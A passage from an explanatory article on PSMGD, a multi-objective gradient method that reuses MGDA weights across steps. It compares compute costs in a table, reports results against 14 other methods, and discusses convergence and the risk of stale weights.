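|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1 | 1.00 |
| PSMGD, new weights every 10 steps | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| PSMGD, new weights every 4 steps | 1.25 | 1.17 |
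| MGDA | 2 | 1.67 |

On these assumptions, a programmer could train with five different fixed weights in the time it takes to run MGDA three times. PSMGD saves more computation as the number of losses grows. With 40 losses and new weights every 40 steps, it needs about two backward passes per step on average, instead of 40.

The researchers compared PSMGD with 14 other methods, mainly on multi-task learning with deep networks. They report that it matched or outperformed leading methods and took significantly less time to train.

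For nonconvex losses, PSMGD has a convergence rate of T^(−1/2) for R, the same as CR-MOGM and fixed weights. Its proof, like CR-MOGM's, requires the weight changes to shrink during training. Recalculating the weights at step t can change each one by at most about 1/t, which is 0.0001 at step 10,000.

Reusing weights makes sense because MGDA's weights often change slowly. On the two-loss test problem, they settled within five steps, and in deep networks they stayed close to a stable average. But this also weakens the case for changing the weights during training. If they hardly move after the early steps, most of training is ordinary descent on a weighted sum, and MGDA's main benefit is finding the weights automatically.

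PSMGD keeps using the same weights until the next scheduled update. If the gradients change quickly before then, weights that lowered both losses can start to raise one of them, which is the problem MGDA was meant to solve.
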